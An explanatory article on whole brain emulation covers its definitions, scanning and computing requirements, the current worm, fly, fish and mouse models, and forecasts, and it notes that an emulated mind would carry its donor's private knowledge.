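# Whole brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence, and the risk of emulated minds carrying dangerous information

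## What a whole brain emulation is

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, close enough to the original to behave as that brain would. The term also refers to the technology for making such models, which science fiction usually calls "uploading". No such model of a human brain exists, but neuroscientists have rough working models of much smaller brains, such as the fruit fly's.

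Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan one brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run the software. Most later work starts from this version of the idea, which Sandberg and Bostrom set out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They wrote the roadmap at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, after a workshop there with specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing.

People want whole brain emulation for different reasons. Neuroscientists could experiment freely on an emulated brain, and employers could copy skilled workers. The donor, the person whose brain is emulated, might get a kind of backup. Emulation could also produce machine intelligence without anyone first working out how intelligence works, because the copy would inherit its intelligence from the donor's brain. The copy would inherit the brain's other contents too, including the donor's knowledge.

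### Some neuroscience

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron that receives enough input fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a long fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions where the signal passes to other neurons, usually through a chemical. One neuron can connect to thousands of others. Synapses differ in strength, which is how much an arriving spike affects the receiving neuron. A connectome is the map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

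Brains learn by changing these connections, an ability neuroscientists call plasticity. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* gives one scientist's summary of Hebb's rule, the best-known account of plasticity: "Cells that fire together, wire together." Some changes in a synapse fade soon after the burst of activity that caused them. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and over days and months neurons grow new connections and lose old ones.

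But the brain's activity depends on more than its wiring. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that alter how neurons respond, sometimes across a whole circuit at once. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008. The brain also contains glia, cells that support the neurons and may help process information.

The hope that a scan could capture a person assumes that the brain stores memories in its physical structure. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. If that is right, most of what a person remembers persists even when brain activity stops.

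### Emulation and simulation

In the roadmap's terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains too little information to reproduce the writer's brain, because many different brains could have written it.

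Sandberg and Bostrom also give a mathematical version. Treat the brain as a system with a state $x(t)$, which changes by a rule $f$ in response to inputs $I$ and produces outputs through a function $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A computer model has its own state $X(t)$, a rule $F$ for how that state changes, and a rule $G$ for its outputs. It simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs, and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as the brain's $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the model's state develops as the brain's does, not because $G$ was tuned to match them.

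Taken literally, this definition is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until two runs no longer resemble each other, so any model of a brain would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. A run of the model would then look like one of the ways the original brain might have behaved.

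Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and set stricter requirements. They define a "whole brain" model as one that includes at least 90% of the neurons in the biological brain. They also define a "minimal brain emulation", which needs an accurate connectome with verified synapses, a diverse set of cell types, several interacting neuromodulator systems, and full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate. Its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the donor brain and for how long, is measured separately by comparing its predictions with the real brain.

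The two wordings differ mostly in what they leave open. The roadmap calls for a one-to-one model of all "relevant properties" and leaves the question of which properties are relevant to research. Zanichelli and colleagues give a specific list, but they also call the choice of necessary details an unresolved empirical question, so the list is best read as their current guess.

### From a brain to a running model

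The most developed scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice. Fixing stops all brain activity, but some of the evidence that this need not prevent emulation comes from surgery. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient later wakes with long-term memory and personality largely intact. Short-term memory is more fragile, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to have amnesia for the time just before the scan.

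Software then has to turn the images into a model. It traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and identifies the types of cell. Typical mistakes are splitting one neuron into pieces and joining two into one. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) adds that if synapses hold memories, software that misses synapses could erase or distort some of the donor's memories.

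The result is a wiring diagram without the settings for each neuron. Each model neuron is an equation with adjustable numbers, such as how fast the cell recovers after firing. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 of these parameters. Researchers set them by adjusting the model until its neurons respond as real ones do, which requires recordings from living tissue, preferably from the animal being emulated. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the neuroscientists in their survey how likely it was that an emulation could, in theory, reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40% if researchers had a structural map of that animal and recordings only from others of its species, and 62% if the recordings came from the same animal.

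Finally, a computer runs the model in small time steps. If the steps are too long, the model neurons start to fire in unison when real ones would not. The brain model also needs a body to sense and move with, either a robot or a simulated body in a virtual world. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people cut off from sensation develop perceptual and intellectual deficits within days. They also warn against leaving out the spinal cord, because an emulation with a generic replacement might spend months of subjective time learning to move again.

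No step in this sequence requires anyone to explain how the brain thinks. The roadmap's central assumption is that complete data about the parts, plus the local rules by which they affect each other, should be enough to produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not the builders understand why. The roadmap adds that builders would need some understanding of function to know which data to collect and to test whether the result works.

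### How much detail a copy needs

The roadmap divides possible models into eleven levels of detail. Levels 1 to 3, the coarsest, model whole mental functions, connections between brain regions, and the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 models a network of individual spiking neurons. Level 5 adds electrical detail inside each cell and the state of its neuromodulation, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals. The remaining levels add proteins, then single molecules, and finally quantum interactions at level 11. Finer levels need far more computing power and data, but the data are simpler and the rules are better known.

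Emulation is practical only if the fine levels of detail can be left out, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An engineer who emulates an old computer can copy its bits and ignore the currents in its circuits, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too.

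Most people at the 2007 workshop thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, while two thought that early emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the narrower question of what scale the brain stores memories at, and found no consensus. A majority were willing to ignore atomic detail inside molecules, and a majority considered structures of about 500 nanometres necessary. Opinion was split on the scales in between, where most of the interesting candidates lie.

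### The ladder of success, and who is on which rung

Sandberg and Bostrom also rank what a project might achieve. The table below shows their ranking, with an added column on what each achievement would carry over from the donor. The entry on individual emulation in that column paraphrases their roadmap. The other entries are inferences, because the roadmap leaves social consequences aside.

| Rung | What counts as success | What it would hold of the donor |
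|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale | Nothing personal |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain | Perhaps memories, in a form nobody can yet read |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and parts list, joined into one map | The same |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | Basic brain activity, such as sleep and waking states | Possibly nothing usable |
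| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning | General human abilities |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity closer to the donor's brain than to any other | Most memories and skills |
| 6a. Social-role emulation | The ability to fill a person's job or social role | Whatever the role calls for |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the donor's kind | No further information |
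| 6c. Personal-identity emulation | A true continuation of the donor | No further information |

The gap between rungs 4 and 5 is the one that matters for questions about dangerous knowledge. A generic emulation could presumably study virology, as a student does, but an emulation of a particular virologist would start with that person's laboratory skill, unpublished results, passwords and memories of private conversations. This would be true whether or not the emulation is conscious or is in some deep sense the same person.

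However, the individual rung requires only that the emulation resemble the donor's brain more than it resembles anyone else's. A copy could pass easily and still have lost the one fact that a thief or an employer wanted. A stored scan may also be sensitive before anyone can run it. In the survey, the median respondent gave a 41% chance that a well-preserved brain keeps enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, and one of the survey's examples of such a memory was a password.

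### Three hard cases

**A generic human brain.** In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer. According to Schons, they extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, roughly a fifth to a tenth of the real number. This is a simulation at human scale. A much better generic model would be harder to classify, and the roadmap is not quite consistent about it. It says in one passage that a model built from species-wide data is not a true emulation, yet its ladder includes a "species generic brain emulation". The sensible reading is that such a model could emulate *a* human brain without emulating any particular person's, so it falls outside the definition used here. It may still come first, as Schons expects early emulations to be generic because researchers will have to pool data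 from many individuals.

Zanichelli and colleagues would not count a copy with plasticity switched off as an emulation, since their definition requires full plasticity. The roadmap is more lenient about slow changes, and says that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably do without the growth of new neurons. Without the quick adjustments that synapses make, the model might not behave like a brain at all. If the builders freeze only the lasting changes, the model might talk sensibly and recall the donor's past but form no new long-term memories. It would not meet the definition, but it would still contain most of what the donor knew on the day of the scan.

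If a copy matches its donor for a minute and then drifts, the drift alone is little evidence that the emulation failed. Chaos and noise would make even two perfect copies diverge, and new experiences would change the donor too. The roadmap allows for this drift as long as the copy stays within the range of what the donor might have done, but it doesn't quantify that range.

Drift can also reveal that the match was a coincidence. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) deals with small rhythm-generating circuits that show degeneracy, which means that two neurons can have very different parameters, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and produce equivalent activity when left alone. Their responses to the same disturbance, however, vary unpredictably. By extension, a brain simulation with the wrong parameters could track its donor through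 a quiet minute and diverge at the first unexpected input.

So a good test has to disturb the model and be specific to the donor. Linssen and Koene propose measuring how the network responds to outside stimuli, then giving the emulation the donor's own cognitive tests, questions about specific personal memories, and aptitude tests in the donor's field. An emulation of a donor with dyslexia, for example, should also have dyslexia. They consider even a thorough set of tests necessary but not sufficient. Someone who only wants a piece of information may not care whether the emulation passes, since one accurate minute could be enough, and a saved state (a stored snapshot of the emulation) would let them rerun that minute.

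### Mandelbaum's objection

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks emulation has been oversold. Its main attraction is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. In *Everything and More* (2022), he argues that this looks achievable only if copying the connectome is enough. The connectome leaves out neuromodulators and hormones. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, modulators act on every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can calm or excite a person quickly, probably without changing the wiring. So two brains with the same connectome could differ in mood, energy and drive.

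Mandelbaum sees two ways to respond. One is to say that the mind still consists of functional roles that other materials could fill, but that the parts filling them are smaller than neurons. Copying a brain would then take more data and more understanding, making emulation a more distant goal and perhaps an unachievable one. The other is to accept the biological theory of consciousness, on which experience depends on the brain's own electrical and chemical machinery. Software would then lack experience, and Mandelbaum suspects that it would lack other mental states too. Wanting something seems to involve feeling something, and beliefs may need desires to produce action. An emulation without desires or beliefs would be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to motivate. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory, not that it is true.

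The economist Robin Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, replies that hardly anyone thought wiring was enough. The roadmap supports this, since it aims at levels 4 to 6 and calls it probably crucial to model all the neuromodulators. On motivation, Hanson argues that an emulation by definition responds to inputs as its donor would, so an employer could hire, train and reward it in the same way. Employers today already manage without being able to check whether their staff have real motives or merely act as if they do.

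A commenter who studied under Mandelbaum objected that Hanson had missed the point. According to the commenter, the paper is about a copy of the connectome alone, which would *behave* differently from its donor, like a sluggish double of an energetic person. This reading seems right, but it limits what the paper establishes, because a copy that behaves so differently is not an emulation under either definition above. Hanson's reply is also limited, because it shows what would follow if someone built a device with the donor's behaviour but gives no reason to think that anyone can.

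The rest of the objection is mostly about how much data an emulation would need, and Mandelbaum has a point there. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986 but still have not emulated the worm. One researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that the diagram does not hold enough information, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Nobody yet knows how many such additions a human emulation would need.

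## How close the technology is

Nobody has emulated any animal yet, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Neuroscientists have mapped the complete wiring of the worm and the fruit fly, but only about 0.2% of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human one. Computer models based on the worm and fly maps reproduce a few behaviours.

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring and, ideally, recordings of single neurons in a living brain. The table shows how much of each existed when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2025.

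| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten animals | About half, at 1–2 snapshots a second |
| Fruit fly | 130,000–140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Large regions, but deep neurons blur together |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Over 70,000, at one snapshot a second |
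| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre | Up to a million, at two snapshots a second |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre | About 100 from one probe, during surgery |

Wiring maps can keep growing, because a laboratory can image preserved tissue for years with as many microscopes as it can afford. Recording neural activity is much harder to scale up. Living tissue scatters light, so microscopes can image only the outer millimetre or so of a mouse brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Anyone who emulates a person will therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure, using rules learned mostly from smaller animals. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median neuroscientist gave emulation a 40% chance of success under conditions at least as favourable as these.

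### The worm

*C. elegans* ought to be the easy case, but it has proved hard to emulate. The 1986 wiring diagram combined pieces of several worms, and later maps suggest that 40 to 50% of the synapses can differ from one worm to the next. The diagram also omits some of the signals between neurons. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

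The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. It connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles, and what the body senses feeds back into the neurons. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical it is attracted to, much as a real one does. But its builders modelled no other behaviour, and they adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of signalling chemicals that the worm relies on heavily.

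Another approach trains a neural network to predict the worm's neural activity from past activity, without modeling the biology. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms made useful predictions for about 20 seconds. By extrapolation, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That is a lot of data for a very small brain, although a model that started from the wiring might need less.

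### The fruit fly

The best-known whole-brain model is of the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2024, and it covers about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold.

The connectome supplied the list of which neurons connect and the number of synapses between them. Software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter supplied the sign of its connections, meaning whether it excites or inhibits its targets. Put as a formula, the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

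$$w_{ij} = W \, s_j \, n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, $s_j$ is +1 or −1, and $W$ is a single constant for the entire brain. $W$ was the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second drove a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

The rest of the model is based on assumptions. All its neurons have the same electrical properties and are silent until stimulated. It has no gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Neurons that release dopamine or serotonin simply excite their targets, and the model leaves out these chemicals' slower effects. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), a guide to connectome simulations, a connectome cannot supply the exact strength and delay of each synapse, the current it passes, or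 the electrical properties of each neuron.

Even so, the model did well. Shiu's team switched on virtual taste neurons, or virtual touch sensors in the antennae, and noted which other neurons responded. They checked the results in live flies by imaging the same neurons, silencing neurons genetically to see whether a behaviour needed them, and activating neurons with light to see whether that triggered the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct, though Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives 95%. The correct predictions included a new one, that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

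This is good evidence that wiring alone explains much of how these circuits work. But the tests focused on feeding and grooming, two circuits biologists already knew well, and the team had used the feeding circuit to set $W$. The result also may not carry over to mammals. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that their wiring drives their function, whereas learning drives much of the function of the mammalian cortex.

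Whether the fly model counts as an emulation depends on the definition. The model has no plasticity, so it cannot learn, and it has no real neuromodulation. It therefore fails the "minimal brain emulation" standard in Zanichelli and colleagues' full review. The web summary of the same research, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), has a looser standard that does not mention plasticity. It requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, simple spiking neurons and realistic timing. The fly model comes close to meeting these requirements.

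#### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, released a video of the model controlling a simulated body. The virtual fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. According to Futurism, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The body comes from NeuroMechFly, an anatomically detailed simulation by engineers in Lausanne.

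The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon had published code only for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper. Eon had not released the new part, which was the link between brain and body.

Eon used a connectome of the brain alone, but a fly's brain controls its legs through the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. So something else had to turn the brain model's output into coordinated leg movements. If that was a separately designed or trained controller, much of the skill in the video may come from the controller. This is an inference from the missing nerve cord, and outsiders cannot check it without the code.

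#### The male fly map

A newer map fills that gap. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released version 1.0 of the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. According to Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, it contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections. Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted an earlier release in 2025.

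Within days, hobbyists were using the model to play video games. One programmer fed frames from the shooting game *Doom* into the model's visual neurons and used the resulting activity to control the player. Whenever the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment signal. Another programmer used the model to steer Mario, but the character ran into walls. Leong took the demonstrations as evidence that the map has practical value.

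Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The model that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been overtrained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's weights until it played well. Many networks could play the game with enough training of this kind, so we learn little about the fly when one succeeds. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that a working sensorimotor loop in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

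Mineault makes these criticisms about the September games and does not discuss Eon in them. But it would be fair to test Eon's video the same way, by replacing the fly's wiring with scrambled wiring and checking whether the behaviour still occurs.

### Fish, mouse and human

Emulation of the zebrafish larva could overtake that of the fly, because the larva's brain is transparent. Researchers have recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and they are mapping the wiring of the same fish. Very few datasets combine activity and wiring from one individual. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the wiring map to be finished in about a year.

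The recording took one snapshot a second, which is about a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons, so it misses individual spikes. A newer method is fast enough, but so far it has covered only 25 to 33% of the brain, in a single fish. Training first on two other fish did not improve the researchers' predictions for the main one. This was only one attempt, but it matters because emulating larger animals depends on rules learned in one brain working in another.

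A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain. The best map of it covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. By early 2025 people had proofread about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

Without a full map, modellers of rodent brains have had to guess the wiring. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland built detailed models of 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex and connected them where their branches passed close together, then pruned the connections to match known densities. The simulated activity looked realistic in several tests. Critics replied that very different settings can produce similar activity, so the match does not show that the wiring is right.

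Brain mapping is getting cheaper. Schons cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, which estimated that mapping a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks that $100 million and about five years would be enough. This lower estimate relies on three advances: gels that swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, Google's AI tool for tracing neurons.

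Eon's plan is more ambitious: according to The Decoder, the company wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Since Schons allows five years for the map alone, Eon would need either much faster mapping or a model that infers most of the wiring. An inferred model might be useful to science, but it would not be a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

In humans, the largest sample at this resolution is a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 cells, of which 104 were proofread in the original release. Researchers at Fudan University had no such map for their simulation, so they tuned it to match scans of blood flow in a real brain, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The simulation shows that a computer can handle a network of that size, but a great many different networks could produce the same scan, because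 blood flow averages over so many neurons.

### Scanning a human brain

One obstacle to emulating a human brain is the size of the scan. The following estimates are rough, but most of their inputs come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

To follow the thinnest nerve fibres, a microscope has to resolve details of 10 to 20 nanometres. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and can average up to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, allowing for downtime. At 10 nanometres, a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain contains $5 \times 10^{17}$ voxels, so one microscope would need

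$$\frac{5 \times 10^{17}}{2 \times 10^{8} \text{ per second}} = 2.5 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} \approx 80 \text{ years}$$

A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years, or 19,000 microscopes running for ten years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes for a ten-year scan. The two figures agree well, since 30,000 microscopes would each need to average about 130 million voxels a second.

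The cost is much less certain. An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, plus about as much again for three to five years of maintenance. A scan requiring 190,000 microscope-years would therefore cost between $40 billion and over $1 trillion. About $100 billion is a reasonable estimate if the machines are fairly cheap. Such microscopes can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run today, and at those rates the scan would cost trillions of dollars.

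Expansion microscopy might be far cheaper than electron microscopy. It soaks the tissue in a gel that swells, so that an ordinary light microscope can see the synapses, and it can also show which proteins they contain. One version, LICONN, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, longer than with electron microscopy. But another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, collects voxels 56 times faster and costs at most $250,000. A machine with LICONN's resolution and ExA-SPIM's speed would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing the scan in one year would then take about 16,000 microscopes, which would cost roughly $4 billion.

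No such machine exists. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres or coarser, which is not nearly fine enough to trace every neuron. The $4 billion also leaves out the rest of the work. Technicians would have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks and spend at least an hour and a half handling each one, which would occupy about a thousand people for a year. Extra rounds of staining, to show more proteins, would multiply the imaging and the labour. Scaling Schons's $100 million figure for a mouse brain by volume gives $240 billion for a human one. Costs would probably not rise in strict proportion to volume, but the gap suggests that $4 billion is an optimistic estimate.

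Someone then has to correct the tracing, which took proofreaders of the human sample over 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, so AI would have to do nearly all of the work. This part of the problem has improved fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, so the price needs to fall at least another hundredfold.

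The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), although compression could shrink that a great deal. The team also couldn't go back to the donor's brain to correct a mistake, such as failing to stain for a protein that turned out to matter. A careful project would therefore scan and emulate several mouse brains before a human one.

### Learning how neurons change

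Even a perfect scan would capture a brain at only one moment. The other obstacle is finding the rules by which a brain changes over time, which are harder to study over longer timescales.

A neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds according to equations that biologists have tested for decades. There are also good models of how its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use over seconds. Lasting changes are harder to model because they involve chains of chemical reactions, gene activation and the production of new proteins. Models of these slower changes reproduce what happens under particular laboratory conditions, but nobody knows whether they hold in a brain during everyday activity.

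Changes in synapses are hard to measure because the methods that show a synapse in full detail destroy it and so capture only one moment. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the field largely cannot track these changes reliably, and that the rules governing them may matter as much as the map of the brain's connections.

Researchers could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways, and preserve them at different times to see what changed. Each measurement would cost roughly $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million including equipment, which is small next to the cost of a scan, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number is closer to what is needed, because that depends on whether each type of neuron follows its own simple rule or its behaviour depends on everything around it. The main alternative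 is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse. This would show every step instead of one snapshot, but with current software each measurement would cost at least a thousand times more.

An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk like the donor at first and then gradually become less like them. Drugs that alter the brain's chemistry can similarly change a person's mood or impair their ability to form memories while leaving their speech and knowledge intact. The emulation could also end up in a state that no living brain would enter. These errors would matter much less to someone who only wants to question an emulation for a few minutes than to someone who wants it to live or work for months.

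### Running the model

Suppose the scan and the rules were ready. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of a moderately detailed model, in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses change only over the short term. Their web summary puts the human requirement at about 10 exaflops, or $10^{19}$ calculations a second, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. (A petabyte is a thousand terabytes.)

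Nearly all of the calculation is for synapses. The model updates every one of them 10,000 times a second. With about 170 trillion synapses and 8 calculations per update, that gives

$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 10^{4} \times 8 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ calculations a second}$$

Most of those updates accomplish nothing, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which at a cautious guess would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster. Even with lasting plasticity added, the simulation would then need around $10^{18}$ calculations a second, which about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could provide. The H100 is a common AI chip, though newer ones are faster.

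Memory then becomes the limit. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, even the idle ones. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, near the top of Zanichelli and colleagues' range. Their model leaves out lasting plasticity, and adding it roughly doubles the memory, to about 5 petabytes. Storing some numbers less precisely might bring that down to 3.5. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so

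$$\frac{3.5 \text{ petabytes}}{80 \text{ gigabytes}} \approx 44{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

Estimates of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation are therefore a little optimistic. Only the top of that range provides roughly enough memory for a complete model. Builders would have to delete a large share of the weakest synapses to use 20,000 chips, and most of them to use 10,000. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation. If synaptic strengths store memories, as most of the surveyed neuroscientists believe, deleting weak synapses might erase some of what the donor knew.

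Renting 20,000 chips at about $2 per chip per hour costs $40,000 an hour. The wider range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, with the top figure for a model that keeps all the synapses. Prices will fall as chips improve, but faithful emulation may need far more detail than five compartments per neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues stress that their model is not an upper limit.

They also compare the requirement with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s belonging to the AI company xAI, which could in theory exceed 100 exaflops. Brain simulations could use only a fraction of that, because the peak figure relies on circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers. Language models use these circuits constantly, but brain simulations mostly cannot. Without them, the cluster would manage about 7 to 13 exaflops, not quite enough for one emulation that updates every synapse at every step. Based on the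 chip counts above, it might run two to ten emulations with event-driven software.

Speed is also limited, because every chip must finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each one simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 millionths of a second to update them. Running at five times human speed allows 20 millionths of a second per step, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange spikes. Running at ten times human speed allows only 10 millionths, which is too short to finish the update. So 20,000 chips could run an emulation a few times faster than a person thinks, but not hundreds of times faster. Adding chips would help until the time signals take to travel between them used up the whole step.

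All of this is well beyond what anyone has done. The Fudan simulation used 14,012 GPUs, the same type of chip as the H100, with a total of about 220 terabytes of memory. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, even with simplified neurons and fewer synapses than a human brain. An emulation at five times human speed would have to run more than 300 times faster than that.

A distilled emulation, a neural network trained to imitate the full emulation's outputs, could reduce the computing power needed. It might work well for the next few seconds of a conversation. Copying how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years is harder, because researchers might have to run the full emulation through those years to produce the training data.

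### Forecasts

Schons expects the first emulations of simple animals such as flies or fish larvae "within years", and thinks it likely that a human brain will run on a computer within "the next few decades". Schons had thought the idea was absurd in 2023, after reading the Wellcome figures for the mouse. The forecast depends on continued breakthroughs and a very large investment, neither of which has happened. It is also for a generic human brain, not a particular person's.

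Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues do not name a year for whole brain emulation. They suggest that with enough research, computers could run a human brain in real time in the "not-too-distant future", but this refers only to hardware. For the data, they recommend emulating small animals in full detail first and using the results to justify spending on mammals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Changes at the US National Institutes of Health in early 2025 also seem to have affected funding for a $33 million project to map part of the mouse hippocampus, though its technical work appears to be continuing.

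Computers have improved about as quickly as people hoped, but the biological data needed for emulation has come in much more slowly. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ calculations a second, depending on how much detail it needed. The supercomputer El Capitan now exceeds the bottom of that range more than a thousandfold, but no human emulation exists. The range has not narrowed much, because nobody has settled how much detail is enough. Plans for a complete worm model date back to the 1990s, and the volunteer project OpenWorm has been working on one since 2011.

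AI could speed up progress. It already does much of the tracing in new connectomes, and capable AI researchers might design better experiments and simulation software, but they could not speed up all of the biology. Human neurons need one to three months to mature in a dish, preparing the tissue takes weeks, and the team would want to see a mouse emulation behave properly for some time before scanning a person. Once AI can do all the intellectual work, these steps would take at least roughly six months, assuming everything succeeds at the first attempt and someone has already agreed to spend around $10 billion. A year or more is likelier, and several years would not be surprising if the mouse emulations went wrong.

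## How an emulated mind differs from AI built from scratch

An emulated mind would get its abilities from one person's brain, whereas AI built from scratch gets them from training. Both are software, so anyone with the files and the hardware can copy, pause or restart them. But an emulation would contain that person's memories, skills and motives, including many the person never wrote down.

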